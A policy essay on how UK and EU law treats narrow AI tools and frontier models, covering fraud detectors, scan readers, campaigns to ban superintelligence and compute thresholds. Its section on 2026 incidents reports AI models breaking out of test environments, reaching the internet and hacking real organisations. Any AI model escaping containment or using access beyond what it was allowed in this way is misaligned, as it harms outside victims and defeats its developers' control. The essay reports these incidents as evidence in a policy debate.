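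Data protection law used to prohibit fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with narrow exceptions. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed such decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, as the lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them put their case, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which would matter if a hospital let a scan-reading system clear patients with no clinician involved.

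In March, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published a draft of *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which sets out three tests for whether the safeguards apply. The system must make a decision about a person, the decision must be significant, and there must be no meaningful human involvement.

A system that only applies a simple rule, such as which types of card a shop accepts, does not make a decision in this sense. Stripe's Radar and similar tools evaluate data about the payer, so blocking a payment based on their score probably counts as a decision, even though a person chose the cut-off.

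Whether a decision is significant is harder to judge. The ICO says that freezing someone's bank account over suspected fraud can be a significant decision, but it gives no example of a single declined payment. Blocking a rent payment might qualify, though blocking an order for a pair of shoes probably would not. Software may be unable to distinguish such cases, and the ICO tells organisations that cannot confidently identify the serious ones to apply the safeguards to all of them. If its final guidance keeps that advice, many fraud detectors will need a proper way for people to reach a human.

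Human involvement counts only if someone with the authority and knowledge to change the decision reviews it before it takes effect. Neither an analyst who checks a sample of blocked payments the next day nor the engineer who designed the model meets that standard. But if an analyst properly reviews each case before the bank freezes an account, the safeguards for automated decisions do not apply, even if the analyst makes the wrong decision.

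The Equality Act 2010 applies whether or not a human is involved in the decision. A fraud model with no information about ethnicity could still block payments from one ethnic group more often, for example because it relies on where people live. This would be unlawful indirect discrimination unless the organisation can show its method is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Preventing fraud is clearly a legitimate aim, so the argument would be about proportionality. Customers would struggle to get evidence, because they know when their own payments are blocked but not how often this happens to different groups.

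The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also regulates banks and payment companies. Under its Consumer Duty, they must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm. A fraud detector that keeps blocking honest customers could cause such harm, but firms must also have controls against financial crime. Neither duty specifies an acceptable rate of false alarms.

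Since May 2024, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected some firms to keep an inventory of their models, rank them by risk and have people independent of the developers test them. These expectations cover AI models, including fraud detectors. They apply only to banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Smaller banks and payment companies can fall outside them. Their main purpose is to keep banks financially sound, so they do not give customers any rights.

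### What a wrongly blocked customer can demand

The customer first has to find out who blocked the payment. It could have been the bank that issued the card, or the shop using a service like Radar, and the message on the screen may not make this clear.

If the bank refused the payment, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require it to tell the customer and, where possible, explain why. It must also explain how to correct any factual error behind the refusal. If it has blocked the card, it must lift the block once the reason for it no longer applies. For bank transfers, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud can take up to four business days to investigate, but it must cover any interest or charges the customer incurs because of the delay.

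A customer who is unhappy with the bank's response can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman can order compensation for financial loss, distress and inconvenience. Complaining to the ombudsman is often more useful than relying on data protection law, because the customer does not have to prove that the decision was automated or significant.

These rights have limits:

- **Reasons:** A bank can withhold an explanation if giving one would be unlawful. Money-laundering law, for example, can make it a crime to reveal that the bank has reported a suspicion to the authorities.
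- **Data:** Customers can ask for their personal data, but an organisation can hold some back if disclosure would be likely to help fraudsters. They have no general right to see the model.
- **The payment itself:** A human review does not have to end in approval. By then the tickets may have sold out anyway.
- **Court action:** Customers cannot sue a bank simply for breaching the Consumer Duty. The FCA enforces it but does not settle individual complaints.

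A shopper blocked by a shop has fewer options. Shops can generally refuse a sale as long as they do not discriminate unlawfully. The shopper usually cannot take Stripe to the ombudsman, because Stripe's customer is the shop. Data protection rights still apply, but using another card is quicker for most purchases.

### Fraud detection by public bodies

The same kind of model has different legal consequences when a benefits office uses it. Claimants cannot go to another provider, and the FCA and the Financial Ombudsman Service have no role, but public law provides other protections.

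Public bodies in Great Britain must consider how their policies affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty because it had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. A benefits office should therefore check a fraud detector for bias before using it, rather than wait for a claimant to prove bias. Public bodies must also comply with the Human Rights Act, and people can ask a court to review whether a public body's decision is lawful.

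An automated refusal of a benefit easily passes the ICO's test of significance, because it affects a legal entitlement. But if the software only flags a claim and an official makes a genuine decision about it, the rules on automated decisions do not apply. Claimants can appeal to an independent tribunal if the official stops or cuts their benefit. They usually cannot appeal if the official suspends payments while investigating, so someone the software wrongly flagged could go without money before there is any decision to appeal.

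### How the EU treats the same tools

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies across sectors and puts extra duties on uses of AI it classes as high-risk. The duties include managing risks, checking the quality of training data, keeping logs and designing the system so that people can oversee it.

Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, medical AI is high-risk if EU device law covers it, as a device or a safety component of one, and requires an outside body to assess it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) explain that the link to outside assessment is meant to spare low-risk products unnecessary burdens. According to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, software that analyses scans for disease is a standard example of what the Act covers, while simple Class I devices that manufacturers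 certify themselves are not high-risk.

Annex III lists other high-risk uses. Point 5(b), as adopted in 2024, covers AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The exception applies only to that point, and not to point 5(a), which covers public authorities' decisions to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits.

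The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties. The National Law Review reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

| System | Status under the AI Act | High-risk duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Scan reader that needs outside assessment | High-risk, Article 6(1) | 2 August 2028 |
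| Class I device certified by its manufacturer | Not high-risk under Article 6(1) | Do not apply |
| Bank's payment-fraud detector | Excluded from point 5(b) | Do not apply |
| Public authority's detector used to cut or reclaim benefits | Probably high-risk, point 5(a) | 2 December 2027 |

So even the EU's broad AI law adds few requirements for a bank's fraud detector, which is still covered mainly by data protection and financial rules. It adds many more for software that reads medical scans, although the Omnibus also lets the Commission exempt medical devices from some of these requirements to avoid regulating them twice.

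### Three meanings of "leave alone"

Campaigners who say a law on powerful AI should leave narrow tools alone could mean that Parliament should add no new rules for those tools, loosen the existing ones or remove them.

The main advocates of the frontier-only approach would leave existing rules for narrow AI in place. Lord Tarassenko and the Conservative plan of February 2024 both kept sector regulators in charge of narrow AI. In its campaign statement, ControlAI praises specialised AI for its benefits to science and medicine and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but does not ask Parliament to exempt scan-reading AI from medical device law.

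Lighter rules are a separate policy that governments have pursued without any frontier law. Parliament relaxed the rules on automated decisions in 2025, and the sandbox powers in the Regulating for Growth Bill could relax others. None of these advocates proposes removing the rules altogether, which would let a company sell a cancer detector without showing that it works.

"No new rules" is more sensible if it means that a frontier AI law should not itself add duties for narrow tools, while sector regulators remain free to update their own rules. Taken literally, it would stop the MHRA from introducing pre-agreed changes for AI models or moving risky software out of Class I. Under the more sensible reading, scan readers would stay under a system that is getting stricter in several respects, and fraud detectors would stay under one that has no check before use and that Parliament has recently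 loosened.

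## Why regulate frontier AI and add no rules for narrow tools?

The case for the frontier-only approach has five premises:

1. The gravest harms from AI come from general-purpose systems.
2. Some of these harms arise while a company is developing a model, before any sector regulator has a use to regulate.
3. Few companies build frontier models, so few would bear the cost of new rules.
4. Existing regulators can deal with narrow tools.
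5. Narrow tools bring benefits that new rules could delay.

Premises 1 to 3 support putting duties on frontier developers, and premises 4 and 5 support leaving narrow tools to the law that already covers them. Some people accept only half of the argument. Lord Clement-Jones, for example, has signed the main campaign statement on powerful AI, but in June he also asked ministers for a cross-sector framework.

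### ControlAI and its supporters

ControlAI, a non-profit that Andrea Miotti founded and leads, runs the best-known campaign. Since late 2024 its staff have briefed parliamentarians and the prime minister's office on the risk that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They ask each parliamentarian to sign a short statement.

People who sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* endorse a warning from Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads that the world should treat extinction risk as a priority. They agree that specialised AI boosts growth and public services, while superintelligent AI would compromise security. They ask the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement doesn't include a call for a ban or details of what the regulation would require. It also doesn't rule out new rules for narrow AI, so Clement-Jones can support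 both it and a cross-sector law.

By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author. The writers declare a conflict of interest, because they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded. But ControlAI publishes a long list of its supporters' names, so the range of parties is easy to check. The list includes the Conservative former AI minister Viscount Camrose, Labour's Anneliese Dodds and the Green MP Carla Denyer.

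About three staff gathered the signatures through more than 160 meetings. Nearly half of the politicians who did not already support the cause signed after a meeting. According to the same post, ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

### Testing duties or a ban?

ControlAI goes further than its statement and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Miotti argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026) that slowing development would not remove the threat. He stressed that he did not mean AI in general, which he called vital for defence, science and the economy.

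Miotti said that more than 70 parliamentarians, by ControlAI's own count, had publicly urged Andy Burnham to adopt the group's bill banning superintelligence. That appeal was separate from the earlier statement, so the statement's 125 signatories do not necessarily all support a ban.

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the group's input. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it. On 8 September he introduced a private member's bill to ban superintelligence in the UK and make the government seek an international ban. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, linked the British bill with a similar one in the United States.

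Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, proposes compulsory tests before release and a new regulator for the largest models. Most frontier companies have already agreed to the Seoul principles, voluntary commitments that include testing before release and openness with government. Ritchie would make these commitments enforceable and keep use-based regulation alongside them.

Lord Tarassenko is closer to this group. According to Hansard, he told peers in January that he thought a moratorium on superintelligence would be unenforceable. He wanted ministers to consult on regulating general AI instead. By June he was willing to go further, suggesting that an independent AISI could advise whether an AI system designed by other AI was safe to use or should be banned in the UK.

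| Who | What they want for the most powerful AI | What they would do about narrow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of ControlAI's statement | Binding regulation, with no details | Varies; the statement only praises its benefits |
| ControlAI and Miotti | A ban on superintelligence in the UK and worldwide | Let it continue |
| Sobel | Emergency shutdown powers; a ban on superintelligence | Not the target of his ban |
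| Ritchie | Compulsory testing and a frontier regulator | Keep use-based rules |
| Tarassenko | Consultation on general AI; an independent AISI | Keep sector regulators |

A ban on superintelligence alone would place no duties on companies for the models they have today, so several campaigners want both a ban and ordinary regulation. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a LabourList article by a Labour parliamentarian, proposes making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and having a regulator, probably AISI, monitor development. Specialised and "tool-like" AI would be free to thrive. ControlAI's proposals, which Clement-Jones described in similar terms, include licences for advanced AI and a requirement to demonstrate safety before deployment.

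Supporters of a ban are reasonably wary of relying on tests. If nobody knows how to control a system that is cleverer than its developers, a test might reveal the problem only after they have lost control. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who secured the January debate, cited a precedent for acting earlier. In the 1980s, the Warnock committee on embryo research proposed a 14-day limit on experiments, when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. The limit barely restricted researchers at the time and later gave them a stable framework. A similar limit would be harder to set for superintelligence because there is no agreed way to measure it.

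### The gravest harms

Some of the best support for premise 1 comes from critics of rules aimed at models. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that lawmakers should usually regulate how people use AI, but they accept that general-purpose AI carries a risk of catastrophe that task-specific AI does not. Their examples are bioweapons and loss of control over advanced systems.

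The case for applying new rules only to frontier AI rests largely on the range of subjects these models cover. Someone planning a biological attack needs knowledge from several fields, and a general model can bring the literature together and suggest next steps, whereas a fraud detector can only score payments. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, on rogue actors looking to AI for help with reconnaissance, attack methods and biological weapons.

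The evidence is stronger for some of these harms than for others. AI agents have already broken into real organisations. A bioweapon, as Wang and colleagues point out, also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so better information removes only some of the barriers. There are no past cases of human extinction against which to check predictions. Ritchie cites guesses by two people who know the technology well: Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the chance of AI going very badly at 25 per cent, and Elon Musk puts the chance of "annihilation" at 20 per cent.

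Premise 1 does not depend on a risk of extinction, though. Lord Rees of Ludlow, the former Astronomer Royal, told peers in June that talk of extinction might be an exaggeration. He was more worried that a breakdown or sabotage of linked networks, such as electricity grids and the internet, could spread across the world. A general-purpose agent with strong hacking skills could plausibly contribute to such a failure.

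A specialised model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than most general ones, and the Conservative government said in 2024 that such models might need rules later. The gravest harms are also not necessarily the most common, since narrow tools already harm people when they wrongly reject job applicants or flag benefit claimants.

### What happened in 2026

In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left an isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models gained access to Hugging Face's production database, according to ITPro. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged the models had also accessed four other online services.

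Anthropic and Meta have had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by other companies, then got into the systems of three real organisations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in the test set-up gave the model internet access.

In September the Australian government announced that in June an OpenAI agent had hacked the website of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed non-public files, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

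The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are good evidence for premise 2. The harm reached outside organisations while the developers were still testing, so it did not depend on a bank or hospital deploying the model. Britain's financial and medical regulators would have had no deployment to inspect. Better rules for AI customers would not have protected Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

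However, the incidents support some proposals for frontier regulation more than others. Meta's began with a configuration error and Anthropic's took place on systems that outside evaluators ran, so ordinary security failures were part of the cause. A duty to test models before release would not have prevented any of the three companies' incidents, because the models were already under test. If Parliament required more testing of dangerous capabilities without also requiring containment, it could make such accidents more frequent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists safety evidence and containment as separate gaps in the law.

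Before these incidents became public, AISI had warned in its December 2025 report that unintended behaviour could, in the worst case, lead to a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced systems. Lord Hunt quoted the report in January. The incidents were far less serious than this worst case, but they show that models can act outside their developers' control during a test.

Dangerous abilities can also appear before a model has ordinary customers. According to Ritchie, Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. AISI reviewed the model's dangerous capabilities, but the government had no formal influence over Anthropic's release plan.

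### Who would pay?

Premise 3 is mostly right about the number of companies. Wang and colleagues describe a small number of firms with immense market power at the start of the supply chain. They attribute this partly to how much data and computing power the models need. Large general-purpose models take, on average, roughly 100 times more computing power to train than earlier systems.

Ritchie thinks regulating these firms could reduce the total burden. If regulators want models to resist "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, they could require this once from each frontier developer, which has the expertise to do it. Otherwise they would have to ask it of thousands of businesses that buy access to the models and cannot change how the models work. Similarly, the law regulates how people drive cars but also requires manufacturers to fit seat belts.

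A badly drafted law could treat every company that modifies a general-purpose model as a frontier developer, and it would then soon cover far more than a handful of companies. Companies often retrain another developer's model on their own data, and Wang and colleagues warn that it can then be impossible to separate the original developer's work from later changes.

Rules on developers can also affect customers, who may get new models late or not at all. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US. Smith blames regulatory friction. Yet Britain has no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7 per cent. The EU does impose duties on general-purpose models, which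 may account for some of the four-point difference, but so may its other laws or the companies' commercial plans.

### Leaving narrow tools to existing regulators

Wang and colleagues give a practical reason to think regulators can handle narrow tools. The developer of a tool that reads medical scans can set aside images that specialists have already interpreted and compare the tool's findings with theirs, and another evaluator can repeat the test. The developer also knows what hospitals will use the tool for and can foresee most of the ways it could hurt someone. All of this is less true of a general-purpose model.

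Wang and colleagues' reasoning does not fully support the frontier-only approach. They think task-specific AI offers a coherent basis for rules that apply across sectors, because tools that make decisions about hiring, credit and housing create similar problems of fairness, transparency and accountability. On this view, the features that make a narrow tool easy for one regulator to assess also make it suitable for common rules.

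Premise 4 is therefore strongest where there is a capable regulator, as with scan readers, and weakest in areas such as recruitment that have no dedicated regulator.

Premise 5, about lost benefits, is plausible but has little evidence behind it. ControlAI's statement offers no evidence for its claim that specialised AI boosts growth. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth over the next decade. The committee estimates that this could be worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year. The figures cover all AI, so they do not show how much narrow tools would contribute or how much a new rule would cost.

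General-purpose models have benefits too. Smith gives the example of someone using OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70 per cent of websites use. Delaying the next frontier model could leave similar flaws open for longer. Premise 5 therefore cannot justify treating narrow tools differently unless they are also less dangerous or already have adequate rules, as premises 1 and 4 claim.

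Rules can also speed up adoption. The committee thinks people and businesses will not take up AI unless they trust it, and that the year's incidents have damaged their trust. A hospital might be quicker to buy an AI tool that reads scans if it could rely on someone else's checks. A new rule for narrow tools may or may not delay their benefits, depending on what it requires.

### Are general models the wrong thing to regulate?

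Wang and colleagues offer the most developed objection to the first half of the argument. A general-purpose model can help to write children's stories, draft legal documents or screen job applicants. Each use has its own risks and often its own body of law. A rule for the model has to leave out the details that make a particular use dangerous and rely on technical features common to all uses, such as the model's size. They argue that rules based on these features cover many uses but have little substance.

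Wang and colleagues doubt that tests of the model alone can solve the problem. Evaluators usually test a model on sets of questions that may be quite unlike the work people later ask it to do. Its behaviour can also change when another company retrains it or gives it new instructions. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues say this would have overlooked how users and the organisations around them affect the harm a model causes in practice.

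Technical rules also encourage companies to design around them. EU law on genetically modified crops covers those altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers responded by using chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations, which produced crops with similar commercial advantages. Wang and colleagues say these crops may carry equal or greater risks. A frontier AI law that relied on one technical feature could also lead companies to design around it.

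Their alternative is to look at the whole chain of events that leads to a harm. For a biological attack, regulators could secure laboratories, screen orders for dangerous materials and license the researchers who handle them. These controls work whichever AI model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none.

But Wang and colleagues would accept rules for models as a last resort, and only if rules about use are impractical, the benefits of regulating the model exceed the harms, and the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. They also say that concern about dangerous and unpredictable uses of general-purpose AI makes some technology-specific regulation necessary.

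The incidents during testing meet the first condition, because there was no use to regulate. They also largely meet the second, because Hugging Face and the other victims suffered real intrusions that the models' abilities made possible. The balance of benefits and harms is harder to judge without a specific law. A duty to contain models during tests and report escapes would have modest costs and address something that has already happened. A licence for every new frontier model would cost more and rely more on predictions.

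Doubts about evaluation matter less for some dangerous abilities. Regulators can worry that a model is able to hack into organisations without knowing how it performs in schools, law firms and hospitals. A failed test can be enough reason for caution, but a pass is weaker evidence because the next company to adapt the model might change the result.

### Would big companies benefit?

Lord Young of Acton objected to a cross-sector regulator, arguing that "scrappy upstarts" cannot absorb compliance costs as large companies can. This objection applies less to a frontier-only law, which would not cover most start-ups. A ten-person company making a tool to read X-rays, for example, would have no new duties. The companies the law did cover could probably afford to document their tests, since they can afford to train some of the world's most capable models.

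Frontier rules could still disadvantage a newcomer that is just reaching the frontier. Established companies would already have compliance staff and a relationship with the regulator, while the newcomer would have to build both just as it became able to compete. It would need duties it could meet without spending as much on lawyers as its rivals.

Large companies also have advantages when there is no law. Anthropic decided for itself which businesses should get early access to Claude Mythos so they could prepare their cyber defences. According to Ritchie, it did so after discussions with companies including Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Apple. A regulator might have given smaller firms and British public services a better claim to early access, although it might not have chosen well.

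Ritchie also considers the risk that developers might share less with AISI if they feared that a regulator would use the information against them. He proposes keeping the two bodies separate and limiting what they can tell each other. But he doubts that voluntary cooperation is secure anyway. If AISI warns a company about a new danger, the warning could later help someone sue the company for negligence, which gives the company a reason not to ask AISI.

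### Developers abroad

American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and Britain cannot directly control what they do at home. Google DeepMind is an exception because it has its headquarters in London. Parliament can influence the other companies mainly by setting conditions on their access to British customers.

Ministers may already be trying to use it. Smith reports that in October they tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and sanction those that did not comply. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objected that Parliament would have very little time to scrutinise such broad powers. The bill had not become law by early December.

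This lever works best on companies that sell to Britain. Chinese developers increasingly release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that these are difficult to control after release. A British regulator could stop an energy company from using one, but criminals would ignore the ban.

Conditions on British sales also could not reliably prevent an accident in an American laboratory. Britain could require a developer to show that it contains its models properly before selling to British customers. The developer might comply, or it might choose not to sell in Britain because of the effort involved.

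Ritchie takes seriously the argument that Britain should remove every barrier and get access as fast as possible. If an American model helped someone start a pandemic, the virus would still reach Britain, which might then want the same model's help in finding a cure. He replies that this argument holds only when defence is easier than attack. Making a dangerous virus is easier than stopping one, so wider access to the model could leave Britain worse off. For other harms, such as a chatbot that has sexual conversations with children, a national rule can protect British users whatever other countries do.

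Having no regulatory powers is also a risk. Ritchie points out that when the US government stopped people outside America from using Anthropic's Fable model after its release, Britain had no say and no comparable power to respond with. A British regulator could not have restored access, but he thinks having one would give ministers something to bargain with.

### If other countries refuse

Lord Markham, a Conservative, told the Lords in January that superintelligence would probably be a "winner-takes-all" technology. He was worried that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build it first if Western countries stopped. He said North Korea got nuclear weapons even though they need large, visible facilities, and he thought superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to hide.

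Markham was then arguing against a one-sided moratorium. In June, according to Hansard, he extended the argument to other restrictions that might hold Britain back, though he accepted the need for some controls, including on information about biological weapons. The broader argument is less convincing, because a company that has to test and contain its models can still develop them. Markham himself supports heavy spending on AISI's tests and on research into kill switches.

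The objection is much stronger against a ban, because if Britain alone banned superintelligence, it would have no protection from a superintelligent system built elsewhere. Miotti agrees, which is why he wants a coalition of countries that would ban superintelligence at home and prevent others from developing it. The coalition would rely on the West's control over advanced chips and computing power.

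Miotti and Markham therefore disagree mainly about whether outsiders could build such a system in secret. Wang and colleagues describe huge computing demands, which support Miotti's view because large data centres and advanced chips are hard to hide. But they also report that some recent systems have reached leading performance with much less computing power. If that continues, controlling chips will become less useful.

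The politics are also difficult. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the US "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligence in the US. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. It shows that a ban has some support in Congress, but both men are opponents of the president.

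Lord Hunt was more hopeful. He reminded peers that countries had agreed to reduce nuclear weapons during the Cold War and that more than 98 per cent of them had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also said that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. That condition means the promise commits him to little for now, but it suggests that the companies keep developing AI partly because they fear being the only one to pause.

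Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term while Trump was president. She concluded that Britain should act alone in the meantime and require AI researchers by law to tell the government what they were working on. She also wanted companies that only use AI, often for much narrower purposes, to report on it and submit to audits.

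## Can computing power or company size mark the boundary?

A company planning a new model needs to know whether a frontier AI law will apply to it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have mostly set thresholds for the amount of compute used to train a model. California and New York also set a threshold for the developer's annual revenue.

Training compute is written in powers of ten in laws because the numbers are so large. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is ten times as high as one of 10²⁵ FLOP, so two thresholds that look almost the same can cover very different groups of companies.

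### Why lawmakers count computing power

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, because it has already chosen the model's size and the amount of training data. The EU's AI Act relies on this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Notification may therefore be due before the model exists and its abilities can be tested.

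Compute is also easier to measure than ability. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission decided it could not list the exact tasks a general-purpose model must be able to do, because such models vary so much. It chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single figure that developers can estimate fairly easily, but called it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

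*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar trade-off in the safety duties a frontier law might impose. Specific rules give developers more certainty than broad principles and are easier to enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. A compute threshold is a very specific rule about who has to comply, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses.

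A high threshold appeals to supporters of the frontier-only approach mainly because it exempts most narrow tools without naming them. Parliament would not have to write and update a list of exempt products, or settle arguments about whether a new product belonged on it.

### How to estimate a model's compute

Most leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer contains parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are small pieces of data such as a short word or part of a longer one. A standard estimate of its training compute is:

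**compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters after an error takes about four more.

Two invented models show how far apart narrow and general systems can be:

| | Fraud model | General model |
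|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10⁸ (100 million) | 4 × 10¹¹ (400 billion) |
| Training tokens | 10¹⁰ (10 billion) | 1.5 × 10¹³ (15 trillion) |
| Calculation | 6 × 10⁸ × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| Training compute | 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Compared with 10²⁵ | About 1.7 million times below | 3.6 times above |

The tokens for the fraud model would be pieces of payment records rather than words. Many real fraud detectors are not transformers and need much less computing power. Even if the bank's estimate were a thousand times too low, its model would still be far below the threshold.

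An error in the estimate could more easily put the general model on the other side of a threshold, because it falls between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. A company whose model is close to either threshold would have a reason to choose its assumptions carefully. One assumption is which parameters to count. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the estimate should include only those. A model with a trillion parameters that used 50 billion for each token, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, would need about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the lower threshold even though the model is larger than the one in the table.

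A regulator can check the estimate against the hardware. Suppose the developer rents 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they average 40 per cent of that speed. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would take about 52 days to train the general model. If the developer reported a much smaller figure but had rented the chips for six months, the regulator could ask what else it had used them for.

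### Thresholds in other countries

The EU has two compute thresholds. The lower, 10²³ FLOP, helps identify general-purpose models. The higher, 10²⁵ FLOP, identifies those that may pose "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause serious harm across the EU.

The main American laws use a higher figure than either. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, both cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In Congress, the bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would use 10²⁵, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, would use 10²⁶, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises American bills.

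| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Main consequences | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Over 10²³, if the model generates language, or makes images or video from text | None | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data | Duties in force; the threshold is in non-binding guidelines |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ | None | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cyber security | In force |
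| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year for the fullest duties | A published safety framework; incident reports, usually within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year for the fullest duties | A published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Sanders–Casar bill | At least 10²⁵ | None reported | A pause until a new federal department has written safety rules | Not law |
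| S. 2938 | Over 10²⁶ | None reported | Federal testing | Not law |

The Commission's lower threshold covers far more than a handful of companies. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that around the time the guidelines came out in July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that had used that much compute and another 126 that might have. The duties at this level mostly involve paperwork, so a much longer list of models is easier to justify than it would be for licensing.

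The Commission's choice of 10²³ FLOP was a judgement, made partly to leave out certain developers and not because models become general at that level. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that the Commission first proposed 10²² and raised it tenfold after a month's consultation. Officials explained that their examples of models below 10²³ came from universities and other non-commercial groups, which they did not think the law should cover.

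The Commission also does not treat every model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP as general-purpose. Its guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech. The model meets the test because it produces language, but the Commission would not call it general-purpose if transcription was all it did well. A chess program or weather model trained with the same compute would also fall outside the definition. A compute threshold alone would classify all three as general-purpose, so the Commission still has to look at what a model does.

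The higher threshold also allows exceptions. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than expected for its compute. If the Commission rejects this argument, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold, so a company cannot delay them by objecting. The Commission can also add a model below 10²⁵ if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the EU market and fining developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The delays that the EU agreed in 2026 for high-risk uses did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But developers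 have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

The American bills are less likely to take effect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before that Congress ends in early January 2027.

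The general model from the worked example would face very different rules in different places. In the EU, its developer would have to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In California and New York, it would be too small to count as a frontier model. If the Sanders–Casar bill became law, then during the pause the developer could not train, modify or fine-tune the model, or release it if it was not already available.

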